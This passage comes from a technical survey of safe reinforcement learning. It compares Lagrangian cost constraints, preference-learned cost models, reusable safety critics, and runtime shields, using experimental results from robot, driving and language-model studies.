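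The calibration can miss rare violations. If the sampled first-stage episodes include no speeding, the search sets λ to zero. The result can also be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those users send. In the researchers' tests, best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and it came close to methods that fine-tune the model. The researchers also applied the calibrated reward to methods that steer each word as the model writes it, but they consider that use a heuristic.

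### A household robot with hand-written costs

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both in procedurally generated homes. Hand-written rules assigned a cost of 1 to unsafe events, such as the robot getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle it had seen earlier, damaging fragile objects near its target or touching a hot stove. The task reward depended on the instruction, and the method did not use human comparisons.

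The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes for task success without a safety constraint.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests SafeVLA models, warns that cost can also be low because an episode ended before the robot reached its goal. Early endings are unlikely to explain this drop, because success rose slightly on every task. However, a cost of 8.1 on the hardest task is still far from satisfying a hard constraint. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which uses a learned safety critic, reports costs 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average.

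### Normalising reward and cost separately

GRPO divides each attempt's score by the standard deviation within its group. If engineers combine reward and cost before this step, the multiplier λ may no longer have its intended effect. Suppose the reward varies by 0.05 within a group, the cost varies by 0.4, and λ is 0.2. The reward is meant to count five times as much as the cost, but the cost term varies by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so it has more influence than the reward. Raising λ also changes the standard deviation that divides the combined score, which changes the weight of the reward and every other constraint.

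*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) therefore normalises each signal before applying the multipliers. This also stops a large spread in rewards from masking a rare violation. If one attempt in 16 has a cost of 1 and the others have none, its normalised cost is 3.9. The researchers acknowledge that the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. If a multiplier settles at a positive value, the measured cost still matches the budget, but the policy may not be the one with the highest reward.

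They tested the method on a driving planner that had learned by imitating human drivers. Both the reward and the constraints were engineered, and the target for each constraint was 99% compliance. The table shows results on real test scenes from an especially difficult part of the benchmark.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Correct direction | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
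| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.84 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.95 |
| GRPO, multipliers, normalised together | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| GRPO, multipliers, normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.80 |
| PPO, multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.72 |

With fixed weights, the planner gave up compliance for progress and became less safe than it had been after imitation, even though its reward included all three rules. The multipliers prevented this and improved compliance on every rule, but no version reached 99% on all three. The multiplier also reacted late during training. After about 2,500 steps, the weight on collisions rose sharply because the planner had started to collide more often.

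### A robot arm with learned reward and cost

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separate normalisation for a robot arm that works around obstacles. The arm's policy was first trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations, then trained further inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action. The reward and the cost were both learned from labels of success and contact rather than from human preferences. The budget for the average predicted chance of contact in the 16 riskiest steps of an attempt was 0.2.

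A safe success is a task completed without any collision. Level I has obstacles close to the target, and Level II has them along the arm's path, an arrangement absent from training.

| Method | Level I, success | Level I, safe success | Level II, success | Level II, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| PPO, no constraint | 54.1% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
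| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo leads SafeVLA on Level I because it completes more tasks. With either method, about 17% of successful attempts included a collision, compared with 25% after imitation alone.

The adaptive multiplier λ may have contributed little to this result. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the chosen step size let λ fall by at most 0.01 per update, so its starting value mattered a great deal. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting λ of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Fixing λ at 0.3 instead of letting it adapt from there lowered safe success only from 48% to 46%, although the arm completed more tasks with collisions.

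At the checkpoint the researchers selected, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. If training had converged, either the multiplier λ would have been zero or the predicted cost would have equaled the budget. The multiplier was probably still acting mainly as a fixed penalty whose strength the researchers had set in advance. They also caution that keeping the predicted cost within budget doesn't establish that the deployed robot meets the original constraint.

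## Keeping the engineered cost or learning one from preferences

A Lagrangian constraint can only limit what its cost function measures. When engineers replace the reward with a learned one, they can either keep the cost function they wrote for the first stage or learn it, like the reward, from people's judgements.

### What each kind of cost misses

An engineered cost keeps its meaning when the reward changes, but it covers only what someone wrote down. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of driving, where a complete cost function would have to penalise aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and settle questions on which people disagree. A new reward can also expose gaps that were harmless before. If raters like quick deliveries, a delivery robot whose only cost is for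 speeding may learn to save time by squeezing past people on a narrow landing.

A learned cost can cover such behaviour, but it is least reliable where failures are rare. Suppose a cost model detects every speeding episode but wrongly flags 1% of compliant ones. In 10,000 episodes from the first-stage policy, it flags the 10 with speeding and about 100 without. The measured violation rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the multiplier keeps rising and the robot becomes overcautious. If the model instead misses half of the speeding episodes and makes no other mistakes, the robot can speed in 2 of every 1,000 episodes and still appear to meet the limit. Accuracy is a poor check for either problem, because a model that labels every episode safe is right 99.9% of the time.

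Engineers can also keep the speed cost and add a learned cost for behaviour that nobody can write down. Each cost gets its own budget and multiplier, so a mistake in the learned cost cannot loosen the speed limit.

### Why comparisons leave the limit undefined

The usual way to learn a cost from comparisons is to fit a Bradley-Terry model with the sign reversed, which assumes that people tend to prefer the episode with the lower cost C. As with a reward, only differences affect the predictions, so assigning three episodes costs of 0, 1 and 4 fits the comparisons as well as assigning them costs of 10, 11 and 14. This is harmless for a reward but not for a constraint. With a budget of 5, all three episodes are acceptable on the first scale and none on the second, and no number of comparisons can determine which scale is right.

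The common remedy is to ask raters whether each episode is safe, as well as which of two episodes is better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is zero. The probability that an episode with learned cost C is safe is then 1 / (1 + exp(C)), which fixes the zero point of the learned cost at the limit. Safe RLHF uses safety labels in the same way.

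The constraint is on the average cost, however, which even perfect rankings and labels don't determine. Suppose four episodes contain 0, 0, 0 and 100 unsafe steps. Their average is 25, which exceeds a budget of 20. A model that gives them costs of −1, −1, −1 and 2 ranks them correctly and puts only the last one above zero, but its average is −0.25, so the policy appears to meet the constraint.

As in Safe RLHF, the negative costs of safe episodes can offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. If each of the delivery robot's compliant episodes has a learned cost of −1 and each speeding episode has a cost of 1, the robot can speed in up to half of its episodes before the average rises above zero. Enforcing a limit of 1 in 1,000 would require a cost of 999 for each speeding episode. Engineers could avoid this by counting each episode as 1 if its learned cost is above zero and 0 otherwise, then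 limiting the share of ones.

### Preference-based Constraint Inference

Li and colleagues address underestimated average safety costs. They argue that true costs often have a heavy tail because one failure leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit more. The standard model tends to learn a more symmetric distribution, so its average is too low.

PbCRL trains the cost model on comparisons and safety labels, with two changes. The first is a dead zone of width δ. For an unsafe episode, training maximises the probability 1 / (1 + exp(δ − C)), so the cost C must exceed δ, not just zero. The second change rewards the model for spreading out its costs, because a policy learns little from costs that are all nearly the same.

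Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe episode a higher learned cost than the standard loss would after the same number of training steps. The proof treats each episode's cost as a separate number, but a network uses the same weights for all episodes. The proof also shows only that the costs are higher, not that they have the right distribution. In the delivery-robot example, raising the cost of speeding from 1 to 2 would cut the permitted rate from a half to a third, still far above 1 in 1,000.

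The width therefore needs calibration. While the policy trains, PbCRL collects new labels and adjusts δ to bring the predicted share of unsafe episodes closer to the labelled share. Matching the shares still doesn't determine the average cost. Policies B and C in the table near the start both speed in 1% of episodes, but C's average cost is five times B's.

The researchers tested PbCRL on six simulated robot tasks. In three, a robot runs under a speed limit, and in the other three it moves among obstacles. An automated labeller used the true cost to answer 20,000 queries, 18,000 of them before policy training. The policy then learned from an engineered reward and the learned cost, with a Lagrange multiplier. The table compares PbCRL with the standard Bradley-Terry cost model and with an oracle that uses the same kind of training but has the true cost.

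| Task | Budget | True cost, oracle | True cost, PbCRL | True cost, standard model | PbCRL's return, share of oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 90% |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 89% |
| Goal (obstacles) | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 100% |
| Push (obstacles) | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 67% |
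| Button (obstacles) | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 97% |

PbCRL's average cost was within budget on every task, while the standard model's was over budget on five of the six. But PbCRL's return was about a tenth lower than the oracle's on the running tasks and about a third lower on Push. These are averages over five training runs, and on Push the average cost was so close to the budget that some runs probably exceeded it. When the researchers set a budget of 20 for every task, PbCRL slightly exceeded it on HalfCheetah and Push.

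Classification accuracy was a poor guide to safety. On Button, the standard model classified 82% of episodes correctly and PbCRL 80%, but the policy trained with the standard model had a cost of 50.8, compared with 37.5 for PbCRL.

The labels collected during policy training seem to matter. With a cost model trained only in advance, the policy's true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over budget, although the difference on Push is within the spread between runs. A cost model learned from the first-stage policy's episodes and then frozen could fail in the same way once fine-tuning changes the policy. Removing the term that spreads out the costs barely changed the final cost on Goal, but it lowered the return from 23.4 to 20.7 and raised the cost halfway through training from 18.4 to 24.8.

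In a driving simulator, the cost covered leaving the road, speeding and getting too close to other vehicles. PbCRL stayed within the budget of 0.1, with costs of 0.07 on a blocked road and 0.08 when changing lanes, while the standard model exceeded the budget on both tasks. For the language model experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on human comparisons from Safe RLHF. With another language model as judge, PbCRL won 82.1% of comparisons for harmlessness, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and was about equally helpful. Their average learned costs were almost identical, at −3.03 and −2.97. This task has no true cost, so the experiment couldn't measure how far either model was from an oracle.

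These experiments support the method under favourable conditions. The labels in the robot and driving tests had no errors, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation. The episodes for the advance training came from an agent that had already learned with the true cost, but engineers who needed to infer that cost would not have it. The budgets allowed up to 40 violations per episode, so the tests don't cover a constraint that a policy breaks once in 1,000 episodes. The robot and driving policies learned from an engineered reward throughout, so those tests show whether a learned cost can replace an engineered one but not what happens when the reward changes.

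### Labels on segments

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method by Chirra and colleagues, avoids the shift problem by using safety labels instead of comparisons. An evaluator watches an episode divided into segments and labels a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. RLSF gives each step a cost of 0 or 1, so zero has a fixed meaning. It assumes the engineers already know the budget.

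It is hard to tell which step made a segment unsafe. RLSF gives every step its segment's label and trains a classifier on the labelled steps. With enough data, the classifier labels a step unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. A truly unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments, so the classifier identifies it, but it can also label harmless steps unsafe. If the delivery robot usually speeds just after leaving a lift, the classifier may label leaving the lift as unsafe.

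This error is conservative. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within budget on the inferred cost is also within budget on the true cost, provided the labels are correct and the data cover every state. Most segments from a competent first-stage policy are safe, so harmless steps rarely get a bad label, but the data may miss some unsafe states.

Shorter segments reduce the excess caution but require more labels. The researchers used single-step segments in the harder obstacle and driving tasks. The untrained driving policy was so unsafe that nearly all longer segments would have been unsafe. With single-step labels and a budget of 40, RLSF reached a return of 24.7 on one obstacle task at a cost of 35.1, while the best run with the true cost reached a return of 26.2. When Li and colleagues tested RLSF on their version of this task, its return was 5.8, against 23.5 for the oracle, and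 its cost was less than half the budget of 20. They attribute this to overestimated costs from labelling longer segments, so their comparison partly reflects the kind of feedback RLSF received.

RLSF also asks for labels only when an episode contains enough states that the evaluator has not seen before. This would be useful after a change of reward, because new routes would trigger new requests for labels. In the paper's closest test of reuse, the researchers learned a cost with a simple robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards, froze it, and used it to train a four-legged robot on the same tasks. They had first removed inputs about the robot's own body from the cost model. On the obstacle task, the new robot's cost was 37.3 with the transferred cost function and 40.9 with the true one, a difference within the spread between runs. Its return was somewhat lower with the transferred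 function. The task reward stayed the same, so the test shows that a learned cost can transfer to a different robot but doesn't show whether it still works after the reward changes.

### A policy without a separate cost model

In long tasks, small errors in a learned reward and a learned cost add up over many steps. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore skip both models. Their method, PreSA, uses comparisons of task performance and a safe or unsafe label for each segment. It adjusts the policy directly, much as DPO does, and scores each segment by

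β × Σ log(π(action) / π_ref(action)),

where the sum runs over the steps, with less weight on later ones. A high score means that the new policy would take these actions more readily than the reference policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. Safe segments should score above the average of the data and unsafe ones below it. A Lagrange multiplier enforces a minimum δ on the average probability that the policy's scores match the labels.

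The labels used by PreSA show which side of the limit each segment is on, but δ is a limit on classification, not on violations. In a simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the limit. An engineer would have to find the right value of δ by trial. Gong and colleagues also prove that performance on the data carries over to new segments from the same source. They say that a policy found safe this way will, with high confidence, stay safe in deployment, but a deployed policy produces its own segments, which the proof doesn't cover.

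The main tests used labels simulated from the true reward and cost. PreSA exceeded the cost limit on three of the 17 representative tasks in the paper's main comparison, while a version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks exceeded it on 12. PreSA's rewards were often lower. On four tasks with simulated balls and drones, for example, they averaged 0.28 against 0.53.

Researchers used a smaller driving test with human feedback to check whether separate safety labels are necessary. They trained one policy with PreSA and another on general preferences, for which people judged task performance and safety together. Human evaluators rated 85% of the PreSA policy's drives as safe, compared with 77% of the other policy's. Each figure is based on at most about 60 drives, so the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are also far too low for a hard constraint.

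### Adding safety in the second stage

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of the stages. Its first-stage policy imitates recorded runs with high rewards, whatever their cost. The second stage teaches the policy to avoid high-cost behaviour with 100 safe and 20 unsafe runs, which the researchers separated by applying a threshold to the true cost. They describe these data as preferences, but the threshold again comes from a safe or unsafe label rather than from comparisons.

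DPO needs two alternatives for the same state, but recorded runs rarely share one exactly. PREFINE therefore pairs a recorded action with one sampled from the current policy in the same state, and treats the sampled action as worse if the run was safe and better if it was unsafe. These assumptions are often wrong. By the paper's own measure, about 62% of the comparisons for one running robot still had contradictory labels at the end of the period examined. A separate term that imitates the safe runs keeps the policy competent, and without it the return collapsed within 10,000 steps.

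Over 12 simulated tasks, the average cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36, and only one task stayed above the limit, which is again 1. The average reward also fell, from 0.87 to 0.65, although Verma and colleagues describe the original performance as retained. The reward did not change for a four-legged runner but dropped from 0.95 to 0.41 for a rolling ball.

The experiment shows that a second stage with a small dataset can change how safe a policy is by more than a factor of ten. The change was an improvement because the data were about safety. PREFINE does not keep a cost or multiplier, so a third stage on data about speed or style would have no explicit safety constraint.

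### When preferences alone carry the constraint

Raters can also express safety through stronger preferences instead of a separate cost. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ask people whether safety was the reason for their choice. In one example of their weights, a choice made for safety counts as 100% certain and any other choice as 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of 1.1, while training on a 100% preference keeps increasing the difference without limit. Safety then counts for more in the reward, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh it. If both segments being compared are unsafe, the label is 50%, so training gets no information about which is worse.

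In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) work out when ordinary preferences are enough to rank safe behaviour first. Their raters have different goals but all subtract the same penalty K for every unsafe step. Suppose the rest of a rater's reward is between −m and m per step and an episode has L steps. The worst safe episode then has a total reward of at least −Lm, and the best unsafe episode has at most Lm − K. If K is greater than 2Lm, every rater prefers every safe episode to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, a single reward model fitted to the whole crowd also ranks every safe episode above every unsafe one.

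In a 500-step episode where a rater's other goals are worth up to 1 point per step, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 points. The delivery robot's raters are far from penalizing speeding this heavily, because they slightly prefer the speeding episodes. The data must also contain the relevant violations, and the raters must agree on what is unsafe.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the learned reward ranks safe episodes above unsafe ones. The gap between them may be small, so adding a new task reward can reverse the ranking. Lin and Brown therefore use the preferences to restrict what the policy can do. They infer groups of raters from their choices, train a low-level policy for each kind of preference, and then train a high-level policy that selects among them to maximise a new engineered reward. If every low-level policy is optimal for raters who meet the condition, none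 of them takes an unsafe action, and neither does any combination of them. Here the preferences come first and the engineered reward second, which reverses the usual order.

In six simulated tasks, two versions of the method had average costs of 0.03 and 0.02, where 1 is the cost incurred by a policy trained on the task reward alone. Their average rewards were 0.93 and 0.92, where 1 is the reward of an oracle that knows the true safety rule. When the simulated raters judged only safety, adding the reward learned from their judgments to the task reward gave a cost of 0.01 and a reward of 1.04. Asking about safety separately was therefore much simpler than extracting it from mixed preferences and worked at least as well. In a toy language task with one question and a fixed set of answers, Lin and Brown's method never chose a harmful answer, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for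 training on the task alone.

The simulated raters all followed the same safety rule. Half of the agents that supplied the data had trained without any safety reward, so the data contained many unsafe examples. Randomly flipping some of the preference labels increased violations but hardly changed task performance.

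## Reusing a safety critic from the first stage

A safety critic predicts how likely a proposed action is to lead to failure later, whereas a cost function scores a step after it has happened. Engineers can train a critic in the first stage and keep it when they replace the reward. The first stage provides plenty of failures to learn from, because an untrained delivery robot speeds constantly. In the second stage, the critic can filter actions before the robot carries them out, constrain the policy's updates, or do both.

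### Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use the critic in both ways. Their method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), defines the critic's prediction for action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. The next state and action are s′ and a′, and the discount γ, which is below 1, gives later failures less weight. Someone only has to recognise a failure when it happens, because training passes the signal back to the actions that led to it. The method works as follows:

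1. Pre-train a policy where failures are acceptable, for example in a simulator. SQRL uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages varied actions.
2. Regularly run this policy with its riskiest actions removed, and train the critic on the results. Data from the reckless early policy would make even a careful action look dangerous, because reckless actions followed it.
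3. Switch to the new task's reward and continue training from the pre-trained policy.
4. At each step, sample several actions and discard those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold ε. Choose among the rest according to the policy's own probabilities. If none remain, take the action with the lowest predicted risk.
5. Update the policy on the new reward plus ν × (ε − Q(s, a)), where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. The policy then learns to propose fewer actions that the filter would discard.

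The published fine-tuning procedure does not update the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of the time during fine-tuning. A four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.4 metres per second after pre-training at 0.3, and fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with SAC alone. A robot hand that had to turn a cube further than in pre-training dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but SAC earned a higher reward.

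These experiments resemble replacing an engineered reward with a learned one, because the critic stays the same while the goal changes. But the new goals were faster or harder versions of the old ones, and engineers wrote both rewards. A reward learned from raters who prefer a different style of movement could change the policy's behaviour much more.

### What the threshold permits

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε for every policy during fine-tuning. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that its training data cover every state and action in the second stage, and that a safe action is always available. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε. With their default ε of 0.1, this last assumption excludes any failure that an action directly causes with a probability of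 0.1 or less, including most of the rare failures that matter for a hard constraint.

The discount also gives distant failures little weight. With the default γ of 0.7, a failure certain to happen seven steps later counts as 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so the action passes the filter. The walking robot's episodes lasted up to 500 steps. Engineers can raise γ, but the critic then has to predict further ahead, which is harder to learn.

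### Why predictions depend on the policy

The critic predicts an action's risk as if the robot will afterwards behave like the policy that produced the training data. Suppose cutting a corner has a 5% chance of causing a collision, and the first-stage policy always drives carefully afterwards. Ignoring the discount, the critic's risk estimate for this action is 0.05, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 allows it. If the robot learns from the preference reward to cut 20 corners per episode, it will collide in 64% of episodes, even though every action passed the filter.

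A critic can also be badly wrong before the policy changes. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested critics that predict total future cost. In the first stage, the critics learned from recorded data, using a method that deliberately raises the predicted cost of actions missing from the data. The researchers used rank correlation to compare the critic's ranking of actions with the costs that actually followed, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

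| Task | Actions tested | Critic as carried over | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | From the recorded data | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| BallCircle | Random | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| CarRun | From the recorded data | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| CarRun | Random | −0.24 | 0.13 |

Three of the four carried-over rankings were worse than chance. For the re-evaluation, Chen and colleagues trained the critic further on the same recorded data, without the deliberate pessimism and without changing the policy. This needs no new interaction with the environment, so engineers could do it before switching rewards.

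Without re-evaluated critics, the policy was too cautious on one task and unsafe on another. On BallCircle, with a cost limit of 20, it had a cost of 0 after 100 updates but a reward of only 54.7. Re-evaluating both the reward and cost critics raised the reward to 580.3 at a cost of 19.2. On a running task, the policy with the unadjusted critics reached a cost of 180.5, nine times the limit. The old critics still contained useful information, since training new ones from scratch on the BallCircle data led to a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51. These experiments used the same task reward in both stages, so switching to a preference reward would add a further mismatch.

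In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with a robot arm that must lift a bag without spilling its contents. A critic trained only on data from a cautious safety policy may have no examples of the arm grasping the bag, so it evaluates the task policy's actions inaccurately. They trained their critic on data from both policies, gave it a smoother failure signal and used it to adjust actions gradually. The arm completed the task safely in 80% of attempts, compared with 38% for a filter that switched abruptly to the safety policy. The experiment changed several things at once, so the gain may not come mainly from the mixed data. Mixing data also requires having the task policy in advance, but the new policy does not exist before preference fine-tuning.

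### When the new reward leads somewhere unfamiliar

On the delivery robot's shortcut through the loading bay, the critic must estimate risk in situations that were not in its training data. Its mistakes there are likely to become harmful. The robot avoids actions whose risk the critic overestimates, but the filter allows actions whose risk it underestimates, and training then favours whichever of those earn the most reward.

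One partial remedy is to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, then simulate the current policy in it. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains such a world model and a recovery policy before fine-tuning, then freezes both. At each step, the model predicts the next few steps under the current policy, and the recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is too high. The predictions can therefore change as the policy changes, even though the model is frozen.

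In four simulated manipulation tasks, replacing the world model with a critic like SQRL's led to 14% to 92% more episodes with failures, although the smallest increase was within the spread between runs. On a real robot arm, the full method had 73.1% fewer failures during fine-tuning than a method with no failure prevention. However, the task reward did not change, and the researchers had collected failures like those they expected during fine-tuning. A frozen model would have no such examples from the loading bay.

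Engineers can instead keep training the critic. *FAITH* (2026) updates its safety critic throughout training and stores old unsafe and near-unsafe experience, so the critic does not forget earlier hazards as the policy changes. But the critic can learn about new hazards only from new experience, which on a real robot may include accidents.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Its filter overrides the task policy when the predicted safety is low or the world model is too uncertain. The filter would probably keep the delivery robot out of the loading bay until engineers had collected data there, even if the shortcut was safe.

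### ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* uses a kind of critic that should, in theory, depend less on the policy. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. Leaving out the discount, the reachability value is

V(s) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ along the path from s.

A robot moving fast towards a person may still have a positive margin, but if it can no longer stop in time, V is already negative. V describes the best any policy could do from a state, so it does not depend on the current policy or the reward. The learned critic is less independent of them. For the continuous-control tasks, its training uses the current policy's next action instead of the best possible one, and it learns only about states the policy visits.

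*ShieldVLA* therefore trains its critic alongside the policy instead of carrying over a finished one. The margin comes from a vision-language model that scores camera images for hazards such as nearby obstacles, calibrated against a label for whether each episode was safe. The critic then controls the policy's updates:

- If the policy's average action has a safety value above a threshold δ, the update uses only the task reward.
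- Otherwise, the update ignores the reward and moves the action in the direction that raises its safety value.

The scale of the reward should matter less here than with a Lagrange multiplier because the reward isn't used in updates for states flagged as unsafe, though updates for other states still change the same network. The gate is weaker against rare violations because it checks the average action. For example, a delivery robot that normally obeys the speed limit passes the check. If it occasionally speeds and earns a higher preference reward, the update makes speeding more likely, and the gate doesn't intervene unless the average action becomes unsafe.

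Despite its name, *ShieldVLA* does not block unsafe actions, either during training or at run time. During training, its gate changes only what the policy learns from actions, and at run time the robot uses the trained policy without the critic. SQRL, by contrast, filters the actions themselves.

The 57% average reduction in cost compared with SafeVLA, the Lagrangian method, comes from five simulated benchmarks. The reductions range from 21% to 74% across benchmarks. Their plain average is 47%, and comparing total costs gives 55%. The success rate, which counts only episodes without a violation, rose by an average of 0.13, to between 0.32 and 0.68. The average cost per episode was still between 1.3 and 6.9, so the policies did not satisfy a hard constraint.

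A test on a wheeled robot separates the effect of the gate from that of the critic. SafeVLA had a safety cost of 14.6 and a success rate of 0.34. Using the new critic as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty cut the cost to 7.8 but barely changed the success rate, at 0.33. The gate lowered the cost slightly further, to 6.9, and raised success to 0.54. Most of the safety gain therefore came from the critic and its margin, while the gate mainly helped the robot finish its task. Training the critic on a simple collision signal instead of the image scores lowered the cost to 2.8, but success fell to 0.31.

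In a simulated car task, raising the threshold δ from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 without reducing success. According to the paper, engineers effectively have to set δ by hand where unsafe events are very rare.

### Earlier methods that keep the old policy

SPACE, the method in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021), reuses an earlier policy instead of a critic, and that policy may break the new constraints. Each update first improves the reward, then moves the new policy to within an allowed distance of the earlier one, and finally moves it to the nearest policy that meets the limit on average cost. The allowed distance starts small and grows when the cost rises or the reward falls.

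Over five simulated tasks, including traffic control and car racing, SPACE had a tenth as many violations as the other methods and earned 40% more reward on average. On one task, it earned 2.3 times as much reward when the allowed distance from the old policy was adjustable as when it was fixed. A limit on distance from a first-stage policy may therefore need to loosen when the rules change. SPACE also applies the safety constraint last, which gives the constraint priority over the reward and the old policy, although the method calculates each step only approximately.

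*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) keeps both the policy and its critics from the first stage. That stage learns a world model and a safe policy from recorded data. It also estimates the probability of a future violation. As that probability rises, it gives less weight to the reward and more to the cost, which is a gradual version of ShieldVLA's gate. In the second stage, a frozen copy of the old policy and a new policy each propose an action. The method picks one at random, favouring the action with the higher predicted reward minus predicted cost. The old policy can therefore guide the robot while the new one is still poor, but a high enough predicted reward can still make the riskier action more likely to be chosen.

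In five simulated navigation tasks, fine-tuning reduced average costs from a range of 1.4–18.1 to 0.07–2.1, while rewards rose. A real robot arm was also tested on reaching targets around obstacles that were not in its training data. It hit an obstacle in 32 of 60 tests before fine-tuning and in 14 afterwards. Safety learned from the recorded data had not transferred well to new obstacles, and brief fine-tuning only partly corrected this.

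Cao and colleagues also varied the mix of safe and unsafe data in the first stage. When the data was mostly safe, the world model predicted costs poorly and the policy often broke the constraints, while mostly unsafe data made the policy too cautious to explore. Engineers who plan to reuse a critic therefore have reason to save failures from early in the first stage, before the policy learns to avoid them.

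## Runtime shields

A shield checks every action at run time, whatever reward the policy learned from. It can determine in advance which actions are dangerous, using a written rule and a model of how the surroundings respond to the robot, whereas a safety critic estimates this from past failures.

### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from two inputs. One is a safety specification, which uses a formal language to state what must never happen. This language can also express rules about timing. The other is an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states. It can omit anything irrelevant to the specification, but it must include everything relevant that the environment might do.

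An algorithm then treats the problem as a game. In each round, the environment picks the next observation and the system picks an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every outcome possible under the model leaves the system in that region.

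One example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

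The delivery robot also needs a shield that plans ahead. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second, has to stay below 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. Slowing down takes 2 seconds, during which the robot covers 3 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 3. With the 2-metre limit added, the shield has to start braking when the person is 8 metres away.

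A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls these pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Engineers can attach a post-shield to a finished policy without knowing how the policy works inside.

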